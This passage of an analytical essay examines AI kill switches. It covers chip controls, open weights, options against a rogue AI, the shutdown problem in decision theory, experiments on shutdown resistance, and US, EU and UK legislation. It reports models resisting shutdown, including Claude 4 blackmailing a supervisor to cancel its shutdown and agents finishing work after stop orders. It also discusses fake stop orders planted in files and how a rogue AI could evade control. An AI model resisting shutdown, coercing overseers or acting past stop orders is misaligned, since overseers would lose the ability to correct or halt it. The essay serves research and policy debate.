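Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and from tomorrow every new chip needs permission. After three years the old chips would make up an eighth of the total, but that would still equal all the AI computing power in the world today. Some old chips would wear out, and manufacturers might be able to add weaker controls to others through software updates. Even so, the mechanism would be much less effective within Christiano's three years than within Hubinger's ten.

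Buyers might also refuse, since few governments would want their hospitals or armies to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off. In August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that any such control would give hackers a target. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the point is fair, because anyone who took over the system that sends the signals could stop most of the world's AI or keep a dangerous AI running.

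The signal would also have to be extremely reliable. If it were available 99.99% of the time, it would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and every chip that relied on it would stop. A longer grace period would prevent many of these accidental stops, but it would also let a rogue AI run for longer after the signal was cut.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. These developers can't switch the models off afterwards, because each copy works without any connection to the developer. A system like Control Room therefore receives no requests that it could refuse.

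The developer could delete the original file, withdraw the licence or ask websites to remove their copies, but none of this would erase the copies on other people's computers. A one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and nobody keeps a complete list of who has a copy. Recalling the file, as a carmaker recalls a faulty model, might not work because people who handed it back could have kept or shared other copies.

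Developers can't make people install corrections either. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep using it. Users can also remove many of a model's safeguards with further training. Developers can therefore dependably withhold such a model only before they release it.

Stolen model weights, like published ones, can be run where the developer cannot switch them off, although fewer people start with a copy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen security to protect model weights. This would help developers keep the ability to switch off their models, but it would not help with weights that they publish themselves.

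A downloaded file does nothing until somebody runs it, and the largest models still need expensive hardware. Cloud companies can refuse to host a model, and the police can seize a server. These later steps are still available, but people would have to take them against each operator separately. Most operators would be using the model for harmless work and would have little reason to obey an order to stop.

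Open weights make a later mistake much harder to correct. They don't make extinction likely by themselves, because a model that can't threaten humanity still can't after a million people download it. But if OpenAI is right that downloadable models will soon match the agents that broke into Hugging Face, people will need defences that don't rely on a developer turning the models off.

### What if an AI had already spread worldwide?

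The hardest case is an AI that has spread across many countries and is about to do catastrophic harm. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice, and found that none was likely to be reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. Walls weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded, while long power lines are vulnerable. The attack might therefore leave many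 of the AI's computers intact while cutting off electricity to the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private connections. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything fast enough to be useful. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be more feasible, but it would require control over many organisations, and a capable AI might not depend on those systems as much as people do. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

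The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. One type of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them for this purpose. A defending AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But the defender would probably need a lot of independence to win, and people could lose control of it too.

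Vermeer deliberately chose difficult conditions. He assumed that the AI was or soon would be everywhere and that the United States had to act quickly, without long negotiations to get other countries' agreement. He left out cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better when people know which ones to target. His results are strong evidence against relying on one country to improvise a response, but much weaker evidence about what governments could do together if they had prepared. He expects that planning would make other options available.

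The most promising way to carry out a worldwide shutdown may be to combine many local ones. If governments already knew where the advanced chips were, and data-centre operators had agreed in advance to respond, each operator would only have to shut down its own machines, which Vermeer calls trivial. But the operators would have to act at nearly the same time, in countries that may not trust one another, and they would miss any machines that governments didn't know about.

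### How much damage would a shutdown do?

The harm done by using a kill switch increases greatly across this range. If OpenAI stops a research job because of a false alarm, it loses some computing time and can usually start again. Shutting down a shared data centre also cuts off its other customers, who may include hospitals and banks. A global internet shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and factories. Electromagnetic pulses could do lasting damage to power grids, and without electricity many people would soon lack clean water and medical care.

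If the alternative were extinction, even terrible harm could be justified. With more than eight billion people alive, an internet shutdown that killed 100,000 people would save lives on average if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by more than about one in 80,000.

That calculation makes the decision look much easier than it would be. Nobody can measure a change of one in 80,000 in the risk from an AI they have only just discovered, and acting on twenty false alarms would kill two million people. A shutdown could also increase the danger. Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic attack would make sense only if it hindered the AI's pursuit of its aims more than humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with protected equipment and its own power supply might recover before people did.

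People can justify shutting down an AI system on suspicion alone if doing so causes little disruption, but the methods that cause little disruption work only while the system is still on machines its operators control. Waiting for proof makes a false alarm less likely, but it also gives a dangerous system time to spread to places where only the more disruptive methods are left.

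## Would a capable AI system let itself be switched off?

Any kill switch is easier to use on an AI that doesn't resist. Operators who control the machines can stop a system whether or not it cooperates, but a capable system that preferred to keep running might first spread to other machines or talk people out of stopping it. So researchers have also worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a competent AI system that stops when told to and doesn't try to prevent the order from being given.

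*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an imaginary agent with a shutdown button. The researchers used the button as a simple test case for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction, and did not expect anybody to fit one to real agents. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for such an agent. It must shut down when somebody presses the button, it must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

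Some AI systems meet all three without any special design. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on them. But an agent that understands its situation and can act in the world, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, can have a reason to keep people away from its off switch even if it has no wish to survive.

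### Why not reward it for stopping?

Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to control whether anyone presses the button. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work, and its programmers offer it a reward for shutting down once somebody has pressed the button. If the reward is 50 points, the agent gains by keeping the button unpressed. If it is 150, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen.

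A reward of exactly 100 removes both motives, but the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed continually adjusting the reward to equal what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this method and found that it gives the agent strange new motives.

In their example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching is 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10, and the method gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore doubles the agent's expected score without changing the odds of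 heads. In a more serious setting, an agent like this might get itself shut down whenever things went badly, or interfere with people who were likely to shut it down when things went well.

The agent would also have no reason to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown button. If it wrote the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when somebody pressed the button.

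Soares and colleagues did not expect penalties for tampering to work, because an agent that gains by resisting shutdown would search for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had a motive to resist, but they knew of no way to build one.

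### The off-switch game

A more hopeful approach is to build an agent that tries to do what people want but isn't sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or defer to the person by proposing the action and letting them decide whether to switch it off.

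Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who judged perfectly would allow the action only if it was good, so letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by not disabling its off switch, because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

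Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, they will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is above zero as long as *e* is below about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot would do best to take the safe option and switch itself off.

The result changes if the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is now worth 9.7, and even a perfect judge could raise that only to 9.9.

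| Option | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who errs with chance *e* | 6 − 14*e* | 9.9 − 10.1*e* |
| Deferring is best if *e* is below | 43% | 2% |

A person who is right 95% of the time is a good judge by most standards, but the confident robot would do better, by its own estimate, to bypass them. It would make the same choice whether or not its confidence was justified. Sometimes the confidence is justified, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

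Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A robot made as unsure as possible would have little idea how to help anyone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also find that a robot needs some uncertainty to have a reason to defer to fallible people.

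A more capable AI would probably be surer of its own judgement, and it would often be right to think that people make more mistakes than it does. Both changes weaken its reason to defer to them.

For uncertainty to make an AI accept being switched off, it also has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an AI can lose its reason to obey if its programmers make a mistake in describing what people might value. In a crude earlier example from Soares and colleagues, an AI that must maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and would have a reason to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because their objection would not count under any of the possibilities it was considering.

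Another limit of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the robot can learn about the action only from the person. If it could learn in other ways, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

### Thornley's theorems

To find out how general the problem is, Thornley proved three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, most of which sound like basic good sense.

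According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The conditions include that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The most questionable condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so it is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.

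This theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button, but Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such agents are hard to make useful. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in the long run to three in the short one, which gives it a reason to care how long it runs. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. It has a preference in the other 30 or more, and therefore a possible motive to tamper with the button.

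The most important assumption here is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally.

The Third Theorem concerns agents that will accept a loss in order to tamper. Tampering takes time and effort, but a useful agent has to be patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. If the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101. More patient agents will give up more to tamper, so making agents better at long projects makes this problem worse.

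The theorems imply that an agent that is sure to leave the button alone must break at least one of their conditions, so Thornley argues that designers should look for one that a useful agent could break safely. He warns against relying on the obvious candidate, training agents to dislike tampering, for two reasons. The dislike might be too narrow, because an agent that has learned to avoid every kind of interference its trainers thought of may not avoid the others. It might also be too weak, because after training the agent may find a chance to achieve its goals on a scale it has never encountered. He thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either problem.

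One response to the second worry is to make the dislike infinitely strong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes that evading shutdown should count as infinitely worse than failing at any task, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents. That would deal with temptation, but Soares and colleagues had already seen a drawback in absolute rules. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown mechanism above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that the mechanism still worked.

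### What happens in a new situation?

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences, regardless of their origin. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who both worked at DeepMind, asked which preferences training is likely to produce in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the idea that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. They call the goals that fit an agent's training its training-compatible goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end had fitted the training equally well.

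They then imagine an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. It can shut down, or it can carry on and reach other states that it can return to again and again. Any training-compatible goal that makes shutting down the best choice must put a high value on being shut down. Swapping that value with the value of one of the states the agent can keep returning to produces a new goal that makes carrying on the better choice. The new goal fits the training just as well as the old one, because nothing in training depended on either value.

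The same swap works for every such state. If there are nine such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least nine counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least 90% of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 99 states, the share is at least 99%.

This result relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have learned a goal, and it must be equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. It must care about later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. No situation it met in training can be reachable from the new one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that the result is a proof from these assumptions and involved no experiment. The paper also cites a caution from Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking Krakovna and Kramar built on. Turner has argued that trained systems do not generally aim at the reward that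 shaped them, so it is risky to draw conclusions about them from how ideal agents behave.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI would seek power in a harmful way, argued that none of this shows what the extinction argument needs. He accepts the mathematics but questions whether it covers the case that matters, an AI whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and which carries on after people have asked it to stop. An AI that resists shutdown when nothing serious is at stake is a different and much smaller problem.

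He first points out that the agent in Thornley's model faces a button that somebody might press, but nobody asks it to stop. In reality, a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its plan is worth +10, and sees a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. The plan is worth 4.9 on average, so the agent goes ahead. Then somebody who judges such plans correctly 95% of the time tells it to stop. This raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 16% and lowers the plan's average value to about −72, which gives the agent a strong reason to stop.

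The argument is strongest when the bad outcome is catastrophic. If the bad outcome were only −20, as in the off-switch game, the plan would still be worth about +5 after the request, and the agent would carry on.

Thorstad also thinks that agents may value doing as people ask. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it until Thorstad tells him to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. An agent that respected people's wishes in this way would not be indifferent to tampering after a request, so it would violate the key condition in Thornley's First Theorem. Thorstad accepts that nobody can promise an AI that always does what people want, and his dog often disobeys him too. But he thinks an AI that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it not to.

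He objects to Krakovna and Kramar's argument because training does constrain what an agent does in new situations. Somebody who sees an unattended albino snake for the first time won't usually steal it, because they have already learned that stealing is wrong. If every goal that fitted their past experience were equally likely, their chance of walking away would be no better than one in two. Today's models learn general ideas such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to obey requests to stop would probably obey an unfamiliar one as well.

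Thornley's earlier paper gives a partial answer, which is that a general respect for people's wishes could turn out to be too narrow or too weak, just as a dislike of tampering could. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and refuse to stop, which someone needs to show.

Carey's result is a better reply to the argument from evidence. A shutdown request changes the agent's mind only if the agent counts what people are worried about as a loss. The agent's choice in the example above depends on the −500. If the agent puts no value on human lives, it learns from the request mainly that somebody is about to press the button, which is a reason to hurry. CoinRun shows that agents can learn the wrong lesson from training, although that agent was far simpler than a modern language model. Thorstad himself agrees that giving models much more practice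 with shutdown requests might help, since current training may include little of it.

His objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorems as independent evidence that AI will resist being switched off. But all three objections assume that the agent cares to some extent about people, or at least about what they ask. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence not to care, and if they are right, it has no reason to treat a request as more than an obstacle. The theorems then explain why an order to stop would not save anyone, but they don't make it more likely that the AI will be this indifferent.

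### How current models respond

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested 13 leading models and found that the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising. The researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. When the researchers also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. It stayed at 72% for Grok 4, and was still 67% when they made clear that the model should comply even if doing so interrupted the task. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

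He gives several other reasons for caution. The task involved no serious harm, and one study of one task can't support broad conclusions. The resistance that remained after clearer instructions came mostly from a single model, which researchers already considered unusually risky. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also tested three leading models, and resistance disappeared entirely once they explained exactly what complying involved. It also disappeared when they told the models why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

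These are good reasons to think that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. It is less reassuring that people had to be so precise, because someone trying to stop an AI in an emergency may not have time to work out the wording.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of Thorstad's complaint about relying on one study. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted stop orders into records of programming work and asked seven newer models to respond. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard tests and 50 recorded sessions with real software developers. They inserted six kinds of order at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether an order was genuine.

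The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on the two standard tests, and in 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The table shows results from Terminal-Bench 2, the test with the most failures. The researchers also ran it without the signature check, and separately hid 32 fake stop orders, which the models should have ignored, in the files and data that the models read.

| Model | Failed to obey, signature check available | Failed to obey, no check | Fake orders obeyed, of 32 |
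|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is giving the order. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned orders but none of those it could check. The fake orders show why some suspicion is useful, since a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) similarly found that external signals do not reliably halt malicious agents, that results differ greatly between models, and that the signals also stop harmless agents.

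Doubt doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models gave priority to the task or to finishing work that was nearly done. When warned that it had almost used up its budget and had to stop, Kimi K3 decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. These are very mild forms of the behaviour that Thornley's theorems describe.

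The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they measure only part of the shutdown problem. Each trial recorded how a model responded to one order during routine programming. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never giving the order. The trials also covered only goals that people had just given the models, not unwanted goals the models might have picked up in training. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the trials from the standard tests as almost certainly tests, but rated the developers' sessions about as test-like as records of real use.

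In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, a model did have the chance to prevent the shutdown order. Claude 4 had access to made-up emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had designed the situation to put pressure on the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does show that a model can respond to a planned shutdown by threatening the person who ordered it.

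### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley's (2025) preferred solution is to design agents that violate the completeness condition by having preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four if both runs were the same length, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

Having no preference between longer and shorter runs is different from valuing them equally. Somebody who values two jobs exactly equally will choose the one that pays a dollar more, but somebody who can't compare being a musician with being a lawyer won't decide because of a dollar. Thornley wants agents to treat longer and shorter runs like those two careers, so that even a much better result in a longer run gives them no reason to stop people from pressing the button.

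Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, have trained agents to behave like this in small games played on a grid. The agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training gives it less reward for choosing a length it has already chosen often, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. The trained agents came close to the maximum scores for neutrality (choosing every length equally often) and usefulness (collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they get).

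Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful by this definition and still give up much of what it could have gained. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or two if it presses the button and plays a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and gets two coins, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5, about half of what it could have had, but still gets a perfect score for usefulness. With ten possible game lengths, it could miss out on up to 90% of the coins available. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

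He compares neutral agents to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise makes the best of whatever time it has and ignores how its actions affect how long that is.

This drawback arises only where an agent can influence how long it runs. For much office and programming work, people could set the running time themselves and lose little. The drawback would be more serious for a robot that had to recharge its own battery, or an agent that had to keep a service running through faults, because both need some reason to stay on. Designers would have to allow ordinary maintenance without also giving the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

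*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the opposite design, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would use that to switch itself off, and people would learn that it had become dangerously capable. Soares and colleagues had earlier feared that an AI like this would manipulate or harm people to make them press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

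Thorstad calls the loss of performance a "safety tax" and thinks developers should know how likely agents are to resist shutdown before they accept that loss. This is sensible while agents can do only limited harm. But if the first serious case of resistance could be fatal, developers would have to decide without that evidence. They would also be competing with companies that had not accepted the loss. Thornley warns that if nobody can build agents that are both useful and willing to stop, some developers may choose useful agents that are unwilling to stop.

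## Who would order a shutdown, and would the order come in time?

Even an AI that obeyed every order to stop would keep running until somebody gave the order. First, somebody has to notice the danger. Then a person with the authority to act has to hear about it and accept the consequences of a shutdown. Any of these steps can fail or take too long, even if the kill switch works.

### Noticing the danger

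*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways people could notice the danger too late. They might not see how powerful a system is becoming. Or they might know how powerful it is but not see that it is heading towards something harmful, and so have no reason to turn it off.

The second mistake seems more likely with AI, because companies advertise how capable their models are. A government would have to recognise that a popular product, which its own staff might use every day, was pursuing harmful aims. Even crude attacks can escape notice, as happened at some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Kahana and Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that better monitoring is essential for catching incidents early.

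More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a year and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Staff who have investigated dozens of false alarms may stop hurrying.

Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A company can make this easier by choosing in advance what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI's default is to pause a job unless staff can quickly show that a serious alert is false. That works for a training job, but it would be much harder to apply to a service that hospitals and banks use.

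### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law requires American AI companies to be able to switch off their models. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to change this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

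The bill applies to an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

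- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

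Three of these don't require anyone to have been hurt, so an order could come before a disaster. But an incident must already have happened, and the government has to find out about it. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while OpenAI's system needs 35 seconds to halt a job. The bill sets no deadline in hours or minutes for the shutdown.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, which is sensible if the danger is real.

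Companies that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, while a company worth $2 trillion would owe 0.001% of its value each day. The Secretary could impose a penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to step in.

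### Would the act have covered the break-ins?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill probably wouldn't have let the government do much about that break-in. The bill's four types of incident must all happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in started in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

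Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the break-in, which helps explain the mismatch. A lawyer could still argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had reached another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Testers need to provoke bad behaviour, and they would do so less often if every success could bring a government order. But the most capable models spend their first months inside the companies, and most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. If the exemption ended when a model got out of its test environment, it would still protect honest testing while allowing the government to issue orders in those cases.

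New models might also escape the revenue rule. Read literally, the rule counts only what a company earned from that particular system in the previous year, so a model released this year would have no revenue to count, and companies now replace their best models every few months. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download might fall outside the bill too. Homeland Security could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year and to consider how companies release their weights.

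In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, when the new Congress takes over and unfinished bills lapse. If it lapses, he would have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, since House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth most senior post.

As introduced, another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

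### What California and the European Union require

California's main law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require a kill switch or let the state order a shutdown. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

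The European Union has more power on paper. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission can enforce these duties and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The act also requires a stop button or similar control on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

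The Commission's power is designed to take unsafe products off the European market. It comes after requests and evaluations, and a model withdrawn from that market can keep running in America. The power would be useful against a model with a known defect that its developer refused to fix, but much less useful against one that was already spreading.

### Britain's refusal

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a long-delayed law on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, hosted by the campaign group ControlAI, would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an AI emergency. TechRound reports that data-centre operators would also have to hold emergency exercises and install systems that could carry out such an order.

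Members of the House of Lords made a similar demand at the start of September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Their leading advocate, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, wanted the power to halt a runaway system before it could damage the country's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

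The government refused on 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation. The Cabinet Office's reason was that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). This is true of AI as a whole, because many of the models people use in Britain run on machines in other countries, over which British ministers have no authority. It is a weaker reply to the amendment, which was about data centres and the systems inside them, because ministers could shut down a British data centre if Parliament gave them the power. Doing so would help if the danger was there.

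The government was still open to some new powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported a week earlier that ministers were looking at ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October they proposed an amendment of their own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused.

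These powers could help officials notice a danger, but inspecting a company does not stop its model. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote eight days away (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. An international agreement would address the problem of machines abroad, if countries could reach one and enforce it.

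### Four stoppages in 2026

People did stop or delay advanced AI work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence about authority and willingness.

| When | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 19 days |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Two weeks |
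| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

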